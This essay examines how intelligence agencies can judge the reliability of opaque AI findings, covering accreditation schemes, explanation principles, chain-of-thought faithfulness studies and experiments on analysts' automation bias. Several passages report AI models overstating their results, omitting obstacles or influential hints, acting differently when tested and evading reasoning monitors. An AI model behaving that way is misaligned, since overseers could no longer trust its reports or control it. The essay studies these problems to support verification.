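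Decoys and planted data give a system something false to find. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy landing craft and false radio traffic to suggest that the invasion would come at Calais. A program that counted boats and messages might have been misled, as German analysts were. Machines can also be misled by changes that would not fool a person. One classifier labelled an altered image of a panda a gibbon, and researchers have sometimes needed to change only a single pixel. The researchers in these laboratory demonstrations knew the right answer, but an agency that an opponent has fooled in this way may record the false finding as a success.

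Deception concentrates a system's errors in the cases where they do the most damage. Suppose a system catches 95 per cent of careless smugglers and 20 per cent of careful ones. Most of the smugglers in the agency's files will be careless, because those are the ones who get caught, so a test on the files will give a hit rate close to 95 per cent. The system will still miss 80 per cent of the careful smugglers, who may be carrying the more dangerous cargo.

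Sometimes there are too few real cases to test a system adequately, as with the NSA's couriers. *Grounds for trust* describes a similar problem in climate science, where data are scarce and researchers rely more on expert knowledge than on validation. But climate scientists can draw on well-established physics, while intelligence analysts have no comparable theory of coups. An agency can stage extra cases by asking its own officers to hide mock launchers or run a fake trading company. This is worth doing, but it only tests whether the system can find what those officers think an enemy would hide.

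### Forecasts and the advantage of a deadline

Forecasting avoids several of these problems. A forecaster gives a probability for a question with a closing date, and somebody then scores the answer whether or not anyone acted on it. The forecaster cannot quietly drop the failures. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, people and AI systems answer the same questions.

An agency could give its own system questions of this kind and compare its score with those of skilled people. The agency would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the model, since an old score may understate a newer system's ability.

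A good score would be evidence that the system can forecast public events. It would be weaker evidence that it can forecast secret ones, because nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known, and few governments will reveal whether a secret missile programme existed on the date the forecast question closed.

Testing a probability also takes many forecasts. If a system gives 100 independent events a 30 per cent chance each, anything from 21 to 39 of them could happen without casting much doubt on the system. Narrowing the margin to 5 percentage points either way takes about 320 forecasts. No agency will see that many coups, but it could ask the system about smaller events that resolve quickly, such as whether a minister will resign or a ship will dock by Friday, and treat the results as indirect evidence of how well the system forecasts coups. This is better than having no record,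 as long as the agency remembers that resignations and coups may be predictable for different reasons.

### Being right once and being right every time

A test that asks each question once can miss unreliable answers. Suppose a model answers 96 of 100 easy questions correctly on a single try. The testers then ask each question four more times, in slightly different words, and the model gets only 80 of them right every time. The first score was accurate, but the model is unreliable on one in five of the easy questions.

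An analyst who got a correct answer from such a model could not count on another if the question were slightly reworded. Asking the same question several times is an easy way to catch unstable answers, but a model that gives the same answer every time may be repeating the same mistake. Models that detect when they are being tested may also behave differently in use.

### Accreditation in the United States and Britain

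An agency that buys a model from a company needs some assurance that the company tested it properly. In August 2024 the director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) announced a pilot scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. The pilot was meant to create a new government standard for assessing whether computer vision models used in national security are robust and reliable (DefenseScoop, 2024).

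According to NGA's launch notice (2024), AGAIM accreditation evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's "model development and test procedures". Good procedures make a model's reported error rates more believable. But an analyst cannot tell from the procedures alone how likely a particular flag is to be true, because that also depends on the base rate in the place where the agency uses the model.

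By May 2026 NGA had launched an accreditation campaign for computer vision models and was inviting companies to a 90-day validation process. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that firms with accredited models could gain an advantage. NGA's director said the same month that the agency was still finalising its wider AI framework, according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). A 90-day process can establish how a model performs on the cases available at the time, but it gives opponents very little time to adapt, so an agency would need to keep testing after accreditation.

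In April 2024, Hughes and colleagues recommended that Britain create a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence analysis. The programme would set minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and require a record of each system's biases and what its makers had done about them. Each organisation would test whether a system suited its own problem, and the programme would accredit the organisation's testing method. PHIA's 2025 analytic standards did not put the proposal into effect, as they have no specific rule for AI.

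Local testing makes sense because a model that is reliable for one task may be useless for another. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue similarly that nobody can judge a system's reliability without considering the people who use it and the ethical stakes. They expect this to require an institution that divides the work among specialists. Under local testing, however, an organisation eager to use a system would also decide whether it was good enough. Accrediting the testing process guards against this only if accreditors can see failed tests as well as successful ones.

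Suppliers also update their models. If a supplier replaces a model that the agency has validated, the agency's record is for a system it no longer uses, and it must run the test again. If the supplier has seen the test cases, the agency needs new ones, and it may not have any for couriers or procurement networks.

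## Whether explanations from the system can replace checking

An agency without a good record of a system's accuracy may rely instead on the explanations that many systems now attach to each finding. A good explanation can feel like a check, but whether it helps verify the finding depends on the kind of explanation.

### Four explanations of one freighter

Imagine a system that screens 20,000 voyages and flags one freighter. On three nights the ship's transponder, which broadcasts its position, went silent at the same spot, and each time a fishing boat was close by. The system reports a probable transfer of arms at sea. Its explanation could take any of these forms:

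| Explanation | What the analyst receives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that weighed most | The silent transponder supplied half the score, the fishing boat a third and the late hour the rest | Whether the crew switched the transponder off or it broke |
| Similar past cases | The five most similar voyages on file, four of which carried arms | Whether this ship resembles them in ways that matter |
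| Cited documents | A port log showing less cargo on arrival than at departure, and a report on the fishing boat's owner | Whether the documents are right, and what the system passed over |
| Written reasoning | Three paragraphs arguing that arms are likelier than fuel or an engine repair | Whether the argument had anything to do with the flag |

Analysts can read the weights directly from a simple model that adds up points. For an opaque model, a second program usually estimates each input's weight by changing the inputs slightly and recording how the score changes. A related kind of explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the result, for example that the system would not have flagged a ship if its transponder had stayed on. Weld similarly defines a model as intelligible to the extent that people can predict how changing an input will change its output.

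Four of the five similar voyages carried arms, but that does not give the freighter an 80 per cent chance of carrying them. The files mostly cover ships that somebody had a reason to search, so they leave out many ships that went silent at night but carried no arms.

Cited documents are evidence about the ship itself. The analyst can rely on the port log even if the system flagged the ship for some other reason and found the log afterwards. Weights describe only the system, so they are useless if they describe it wrongly. Written reasoning falls in between, since it may mention facts that the analyst can look up.

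### The four NIST principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published principles for systems that are meant to be explainable. According to Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they are:

1. *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
2. *Meaningful*: the intended users can understand the explanation.
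3. *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
4. *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The principle of explanation sets no standard of quality, so a wrong or unreadable explanation would satisfy it. Phillips and colleagues illustrate knowledge limits with a program that classifies birds. It should report that it found no bird if given a picture of an apple, and that the image is too poor to identify the species if given a blurred picture of a bird.

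An explanation can be meaningful without being accurate, which is usually how one that sounds right misleads. Phillips and colleagues also separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision it explains. If a power fault had silenced the transponder, the system might correctly report that the silence triggered its flag, and the explanation would be accurate even though the finding was false. The finding could also be correct and the explanation inaccurate, if the freighter did carry arms but the system flagged it because of the country where it was registered and gave the transponder as the reason.

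So even a perfectly accurate explanation cannot replace checking, though it can show the analyst what to check, in this case whether the ship had reported a power fault.

Making an explanation more accurate can also make it harder to understand. A complete account of a neural network's calculations would be accurate but unreadable, and a clear one-sentence summary would leave out nearly everything. Weld proposed letting users ask questions until they were satisfied. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could hold a two-way conversation about its results. Language models now do this routinely, but their replies may not describe what happened inside the model, so a user could be satisfied and still misinformed.

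### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

Psychologists found reasons for concern long before language models. Weld cites Koehler's finding that presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true. Lombrozo found that people prefer a simple explanation to one that combines two causes, even when the combination is more probable. For example, an arms transfer is a simpler explanation than a power fault plus a fishing boat that happened to be working nearby.

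Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with AI advice in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants did tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The participants were not intelligence analysts and the systems are now old, but the result fits Koehler's earlier finding, which did not involve AI.

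This could harm an assessment, as an example with invented figures shows. An analyst reviews 100 findings, of which 70 are true. Without explanations, she accepts 56 true findings and 12 false ones, so 82 per cent of what she accepts is true. With explanations, she accepts 63 true findings and 18 false ones. She misses fewer true findings, but the share of accepted findings that are true falls to 78 per cent.

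An explanation is evidence for a finding only if true findings come with convincing explanations more often than false ones do. If a language model can write equally persuasive explanations for both, reading one should not make an analyst more confident. An agency could measure the difference by giving analysts explained findings that it already knows to be true or false and counting how often they find each kind convincing.

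### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They cannot simply read this off the model's internal calculations, so they often plant a misleading hint in a question and see whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's 39 per cent, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026).

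Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential when the model switched to the hinted answer.

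Five of the hints consisted of added text, and these changed the answer 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict it. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale words and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models:

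| Source of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

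The two methods probably disagree about the professor largely because the word search accepts any mention of him, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on his opinion. Young did not compare either method with hand-labelled cases, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the true rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here against 39 per cent in the earlier test, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Still, both methods found a substantial share of cases in which the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

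The final answers mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning did. A simple keyword count found it in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers that a user would see. In a companion study of 10,506 cases, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 per cent and in neither in 11.8 per cent. None of 819 final answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it.

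Young suggests that this is a by-product of training that rewards correct final answers, not deliberate deception. The keyword count may exaggerate the gap, because the reasoning often runs to thousands of words and a term such as "source" or "pattern" can appear by chance. But an agency whose supplier shows only the answer should still expect to miss much of what the reasoning would reveal.

The freighter's file might contain something much like a planted hint, such as a tag from a partner service that reads "suspected smuggler". If the tag led the system to flag the ship but the written reasoning mentions only the transponder, the analyst may later come across the partner's suspicion and count it a second time, as independent corroboration.

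### Unfaithful or merely incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint does not make reasoning unfaithful. A short text cannot include everything that affected a calculation spread across a network, so the reasoning may be accurate but incomplete.

They began with three small models and reproduced the usual result, in which at least 80 per cent of the reasoning was unfaithful by the hint test in every setting. They then replaced the reasoning that had failed with three dots. In many settings the answer changed more than 20 per cent of the time, and in one, 60 per cent. The written steps had therefore affected the answer in those cases, even though they never mentioned the hint.

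Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question to see whether the models would mention the hint if given more chances. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent. For the other two, it stayed below 50 per cent. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares marking an option.

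They are right that an omission is not a falsehood, but an analyst needs more than the absence of falsehood, because the missing factor may be the one that would discredit the finding. The figure of 90 per cent in 16 attempts is not very reassuring either. If the attempts are independent, a 13 per cent chance of a mention in each is enough to produce it, and an analyst will normally read only one explanation.

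Running the system several times and comparing its explanations takes little effort and may reveal that somebody's opinion influenced the result. It is less likely to reveal the influence of a partner's tag in a database, which is closer to the metadata hint. A more direct test is to delete the tag and run the system again. If the flag disappears, the tag mattered, even if the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

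### Systems' reports on their own work

AI agents also write accounts of what they did and how well it went. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing, the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch AI could tell because it could check the write-ups against a measured benchmark, which an agency investigating a freighter would not have.

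In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported a different fault in two new models. In two tests, they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on OpenAI's safety report, notes that, in at least some tests, one of the models was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

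Suppose the analyst in the freighter case tells an agent to look for innocent explanations, but the agent cannot open the harbour's repair records. If it reports that it found no evidence of a repair, the statement is true but very misleading. The software that runs the agent can keep its own log of every file the agent requested and every error it received. An analyst who wants to know what the agent searched should read that log as well as the agent's account.

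### Rudin's case for models people can follow

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks it is a mistake to try to explain opaque models when the stakes are high. According to Phillips and colleagues, she recommends avoiding an opaque model unless someone can prove that no understandable model is as accurate. She also denies that understandable models must be less accurate.

One argument against added explanations is that a simple explanation fitted to an opaque model has to differ from it somewhere, since otherwise the agency could use the explanation as its model and discard the original. The two may differ in the cases that matter most. If the opaque model flags 200 of the 20,000 voyages, a rule that never flags anything agrees with it 99 per cent of the time but explains none of the flags.

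Weld describes models that add up a separate curve for each input, with extra terms for pairs of inputs. Caruana and colleagues found these competitive with neural networks in accuracy on problems with a moderate number of meaningful inputs. Like the neural network trained on hospital data, one such model wrongly predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma. But doctors could see that the asthma term lowered the predicted risk, and an expert could correct the mistake by setting that term to zero.

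The usual objection to banning opaque models is that analysts would miss some real patterns. Rudin's proposal suits ships' tracks fairly well, because speed, silence and distance from other boats all mean something to an analyst. Satellite photographs suit it less well, because they have millions of pixels that mean nothing individually. Weld adds that even a model people can follow may overwhelm them if it has too many inputs. If a model that analysts can follow catches 70 smugglers in 100 and an opaque one catches 85 with the same false alarm rate, refusing the opaque model lets 15 more through. London made much the same argument about medical tools.

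Rudin's exception is meant for such cases, but it requires proof that nobody is likely to have, because nobody can try every model that analysts could follow. A more practical rule would require the agency to build the best such model it can and score it against the opaque model on the same cases. Even then, with only 30 known smugglers, a score of 25 against 21 could well be due to chance.

When the comparison is that close, I would use the followable model unless there is a good reason to prefer the opaque one, at least for findings that support an assessment. Analysts can find and correct a followable model's mistakes, and the agency can still use the opaque one for leads. One disadvantage of followable models, which matters more in intelligence than in medicine, is that smugglers can follow them too. Phillips and colleagues warn that someone who combines several explanations may work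 out how a system operates.

### Insights that a willing expert cannot explain

Everything so far assumes that a good explanation exists and that the difficulty is getting the system to give it. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that explanation can fail even when an honest expert is trying to help. They treat the expert's knowledge as a network of N concepts, one of which the listener does not yet understand. The listener already knows K of the others. The expert tries one concept at a time until reaching a shared one, then builds a path from it to the new idea. If every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

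N ÷ (K + 1)

An expert who knows 300 concepts, 10 of them shared, would need about 27 attempts. An expert who knew 600 concepts, still with 10 shared, would need twice as many attempts.

Neither person knows K, the number of concepts they share, so failures can make them think they share fewer than they hoped. They should stop when the expected benefit of another attempt is worth less than the time it takes. Suppose a successful explanation is worth 100 minutes of an analyst's time, each attempt takes 15 minutes, and the analyst initially considers every possible value of K equally likely. Her estimated chance of success is one half on the first attempt, one third on the second if the first fails, and one seventh on the sixth if the first five fail. The sixth attempt is therefore worth about 14 minutes, so she stops after five. If 10 of the 300 concepts are in fact shared, there is an 84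 per cent chance that all five attempts fail and she reasonably gives up, even though a later attempt could have succeeded.

Truong and colleagues infer that people may always need to trust complex AI systems to some extent, and that developers should build verifiable records of the systems' reliability in particular fields. They consider trust an inferior substitute because someone who accepts an idea on trust cannot adapt it or pass it on properly. Fluent but spurious explanations may also lead people to stop asking for real ones.

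Several of their assumptions make explanation easier than it is in practice, which strengthens the argument. They assume that both people are honest, want the same thing and communicate perfectly, and that the listener accepts any path to the new idea, however long. Real knowledge also has fewer connections than they assume, which would make the search harder.

But the expert in the model picks concepts without knowing which ones the listener knows, and a real expert can ask. If the expert asked whether anything in half the list was familiar, and kept halving, nine questions would be enough to find a shared concept among the 299. This overstates the gain, because looking over a long list takes longer than considering one concept, but a conversation is still much more efficient than guessing.

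The result is also about how long an explanation takes, not whether one is possible. In this model, an expert who never stops will always find a shared concept if one exists. An analyst with a month might therefore get an explanation that an analyst with an hour could not, and some of what looks inexplicable may only need more time to explain than the deadline allows.

The assumptions fit AI less well than Truong and colleagues think. They think machines are close to ideal explainers because machines have no incentive to withhold information and can put tacit knowledge into words. Young's and OpenAI's results suggest otherwise, because models often omit what influenced their answers or blocked their work. An opaque network may not even contain a path of human concepts.

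Their model also defines an explanation as successful once the listener can connect the new idea to something familiar, which can happen even when the idea is false. An analyst can connect a silent transponder and a nearby fishing boat to an arms transfer as easily as to a power fault and a coincidence. The analyst might understand exactly why the system flagged the freighter, but the coastguard would still have to search the hold to find out whether it contained arms.

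## How analysts treat conclusions they cannot reproduce

If nobody can search the freighter's hold, the analyst still has to decide how much weight to give the system's finding. She may trust the system too much or too little. Researchers have studied both mistakes, often in experiments on people outside intelligence. Much of the evidence about intelligence analysts comes from interviews.

### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

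Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that automation bias takes two forms. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong output, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alert. With the fishing boats, a coastguard officer would make an error of commission by reporting one of the 49 harmless flagged boats as a smuggler without looking further, and an error of omission by ignoring an informant's tip about a boat because the classifier had not flagged it. An officer averse to the classifier might throw away the whole list because one flag had proved false, even though a flagged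 boat is about 12 times as likely as the average boat to carry arms.

A single decision seldom reveals either bias. An analyst who rejects a true finding from an untested system is not showing aversion, because she had no evidence that the system was reliable. An analyst who accepts a false finding from a system with an excellent record may just have been unlucky. To identify a bias, researchers need to know how reliable the system was and what the analyst knew about it.

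On 3 July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The disaster was thoroughly investigated but is still hard to classify. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its output. In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) describe conflicting information. Officers reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but its transponder indicated a commercial flight, and other data conflicted too. On this account, the crew misread mixed signals, and distrust of a machine may have had little to do with it.

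### Horowitz and Kahn's experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, on a task with known answers. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each.

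In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained.

Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of a change depended partly on the participant's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with quiz questions and questions about familiarity and experience. The estimated chance was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's peak to overconfidence, because people who know a little about AI think they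 understand it but don't yet recognise its limits.

This measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it shows how much people relied on the AI but not whether they relied on it too much. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing is sensible to follow a well-tested adviser, so some of the extra reliance in the middle of the range may have been good judgement.

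Another result supports Horowitz and Kahn's view more directly. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped them choose which advice to take.

An intelligence analyst usually has more than the ten seconds allowed in the task and can talk to colleagues, which should make mistakes less likely. But the participants could see most of the aircraft for themselves, whereas the analyst with the two trading companies has no picture to compare with the system's answer.

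### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture.

Across all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The estimates allow for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, so the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft does not by itself explain the gap.

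The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but their totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are about what all the easier rounds with AI advice would add up to. If they counted all those rounds, the figures for "rejected" advice include many people who had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

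The researchers suggest that the cadets resisted wrong advice better because of their training, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets took part three years after the public did, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and people who choose a military academy may differ from other students in ways the researchers did not measure. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they could act.

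In both experiments, "AI" was only a label on a recommendation whose correctness the researchers had set. The results show how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. A language model's advice may be more persuasive because it can include several paragraphs of fluent reasoning.

### Whether people use what they know about reliability

An agency that attaches an error rate or a warning to a finding needs its readers to take notice. The cadets did so to some extent, changing 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. In the matched public sample, the description made almost no difference (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). In the full nine-country survey, it mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI more than average.

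Experienced analysts may not use such information consistently either. Dreslin and Baweja, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, cite a 2025 study by Dhami and colleagues that compared verbal and visual expressions of uncertainty in intelligence analysis. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to the verbal ones but interpreted every format inconsistently. Dreslin and Baweja also cite a study that found certifying an AI system raised novices' trust but could lower the trust of experts who saw the certificate as marketing. An accreditation scheme might therefore reassure new analysts more than experienced ones, regardless of how well the system was tested.

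Dreslin and Baweja say it is unclear how analysts use the uncertainty that large AI models report about their own output. In July 2025 they proposed to find out by interviewing analysts and showing them examples.

A system's good record can encourage carelessness. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an analyst catches half the errors of a system that is wrong one time in ten, but only a tenth of the errors of a system that is wrong one time in a hundred. Of 1,000 findings from each, she would pass on 50 false ones from the first system and nine from the second. The second system makes one-tenth as many errors, but she would still pass on between a fifth and a sixth as many false findings.

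### Thirty incidents from US intelligence work

Stephen Dorton and S. B. Harper studied trust in AI among people who work in US intelligence. They used the critical incident technique, which asks people to recount a particular event instead of giving general opinions. Each of the 29 participants described an occasion when they had gained or lost trust in an AI system at work, and one described two, for a total of 30 incidents. The participants included collectors as well as analysts, and came from various parts of the military and the intelligence agencies.

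Earlier research had treated trust mainly as a matter between a user and a machine. In a further analysis of the same incidents, Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, found 27 effects of *other people's* dealings with the system:

| Stage | What affected the participant's trust | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the system | 10 |
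| Before use | How well other people had labelled or prepared its data | 7 |
| During use | Whether people who were not using the system confirmed its output | 4 |
| During use | Colleagues could not recognise the system's errors | 2 |
| During use | Technical help was close at hand | 1 |
| After use | Colleagues misused the output, or their use of it was unclear | 2 |
| After use | The participant had no way to report problems to the developers | 1 |

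In 17 of the 27 cases, the factors that mattered arose before the participant used the system. Analysts who could not follow a program's steps could still ask who had built it and how. One participant distrusted a system because the analysts who labelled its training data varied in ability and were not allowed to answer "I don't know". This is a good reason for doubt, because a system trained on guesses learns to reproduce them. User involvement is weaker evidence, because it may make a system more useful without making its findings more accurate.

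Four cases involved confirmation from people who had reached their conclusions without the AI. One participant asked another intelligence unit, which confirmed that a threat the AI had identified was in the area. In another case, outside analysts said the AI's output must be wrong, but it was right. Analysts who consult another unit should therefore ask what its answer is based on, since the unit may have looked at the same intercepts or simply found the claim hard to believe.

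These incidents show what can affect trust but not how often, since people tend to remember striking events. Dorton did not measure whether each system deserved the trust it gained or lost. He also acknowledges that some cases may be about a system's performance or its fitness for the work rather than trust. The interviews predate ChatGPT, so they reveal little about how analysts treat a system that can produce arguments for its findings.

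### How data analysts check an AI's work

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 people who analyse data at a large software company as they checked work by an OpenAI tool that writes and runs code. In one task, the tool had to find how many items bought in November were later returned, but it counted every unit returned instead of counting different products. Participants thought aloud as they worked and could open the original data, the intermediate tables, the code and the tool's explanation.

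The researchers recorded 52 attempts to check an analysis, and in 39 of them the analysis contained an error. In 41 of the 52, the participant began by following what the AI had done, often turning to the data for support. Participants noticed a possible problem 31 times without yet having confirmed an error, and in 17 of those cases they then looked mainly at the data.

Many analysts used quick plausibility tests. One wanted to see whether a set of percentages added up to 100, another thought 2,800 flights in a day seemed like a lot, and a third noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Gu and colleagues recommend tests like these because they take seconds and can show analysts where to look more closely.

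An intelligence analyst can use the same kind of test on an opaque finding. If a system reports a ship in two distant ports on the same afternoon, the report contains an error. But many plausibility tests compare a finding with what the analyst already believes, and those beliefs may be wrong. The Israeli officers who thought the Hamas attack plan was beyond the group's abilities were in effect applying a plausibility test. Tests based on arithmetic or geography are safer than tests based on a view of what an adversary would do.

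Some participants redid parts of the work, for example by filtering a table themselves and comparing their row count with the AI's. When a finding rests on too many records to check them all, an analyst can redo the work on a random sample. This usually reveals widespread errors but is likely to miss a single decisive one. If the finding depends on one wrongly merged identity among 5,000 records, a sample of 30 has a 0.6 per cent chance of including it.

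Participants sometimes made mistakes by relying on the AI's own account. One reviewed the original data by hand but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what answer to expect. That expectation was wrong, but the AI's answer matched it, so the participant accepted the answer. Analysts could partly protect themselves by writing down the answer they expect before they read the AI's explanation.

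In at least five of the 39 attempts that involved an error, the researchers never recorded the participant noticing a problem. Conditions were favourable for catching errors, since an introductory task had shown all participants that the AI could be wrong and they had no time limit on any analysis. An analyst who has a deadline and expects the system to be right would probably miss more.

The study has clear limits. It describes behaviour without comparing different ways of checking, the researchers chose most of the tasks because they contained errors, and the AI tool dates from 2023. Participants could not ask the tool follow-up questions, which they would normally do. However, they could open everything it had used, and most began by following its steps. An analyst cannot do that with a finding from an opaque system, so she would have to depend more on plausibility tests, samples and other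 people.

### Setting a finding aside or passing it on

An analyst who cannot check a finding may leave it out. When an event went unreported, one of Dorton's participants could not tell whether the AI had missed it or a person had disregarded the AI's flag. If analysts do not record the findings they reject, the agency may wrongly blame the system or the analysts for a mistake the other made. It also cannot learn whether the rejected findings were true, so it cannot judge whether its analysts are too reluctant to use AI findings.

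Others pass a finding on without examining it. In another incident, the AI produced a figure quickly, while the analysts needed a month or longer to work out the actual answer. By the time they offered a range, which was less satisfying than a single number, people had "already latched on to the AI output". The analysts then had to tell those people to let their bosses know they had been wrong. An agency could reduce the problem by holding back the AI's figure or by attaching an error range to it from the start.

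None of these studies measured how often intelligence analysts set findings aside or pass them on unexamined. The incidents show only that both happen.

### Whether analysts are losing the skill to notice errors

Two of the people Dorton studied had lost trust in a system because their colleagues could no longer tell when it was wrong. One said the specialists were not "able to pick out errors" and no longer had to think critically. Dorton reports that in both cases people had come to depend on the AI and no longer learned or maintained the knowledge they needed. The evidence is firsthand, but it consists of only two accounts, and nobody tested the colleagues before and after the system arrived.

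The evidence is better on how analysts acquire the skill. For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong interviewed six experienced defence intelligence analysts in about 2021 and asked each to describe a memorable task from start to finish. One described going through reports and sorting the normal from the unusual, which depends on knowing what normal looks like. Hepenstal and colleagues conclude that analysts build this knowledge by reading reports over time. Analysts also learn from having to defend their claims and from peer review, where a colleague may point out that a draft never explains why its findings matter.

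A system that reads the reports and presents only the unusual ones would save an analyst time but give her less practice. Hepenstal and colleagues want designers to avoid this by making systems transparent enough for analysts to keep using and developing their expertise. Their interviews make a loss of skill plausible but do not show that it has happened, because the researchers asked how people had learned and did not measure whether anyone's skills had declined.

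The data analysts' behaviour is consistent with this. Those who were used to looking for problems in data tended to start with a plan for finding errors. Several who could not fully understand the code were less confident in their checks, while others managed by translating it into a language they knew. People probably check best when they have done similar work themselves, but a study of 22 people cannot establish this.

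Some in the US intelligence profession go further and argue that generative AI is changing how analysts think. They fear that junior analysts who work with a model will have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach judgement, that models will steer analysts towards the most common interpretation, and that analysts under pressure may accept a model's text uncritically. They propose that analysts mark what a model contributed, use several models, protect formal dissent and investigate cases where AI led to a mistaken assessment. The argument draws on theories of how people think together, not on tests of analysts' skills, but most of the remedies would be worthwhile even if the fears proved exaggerated.

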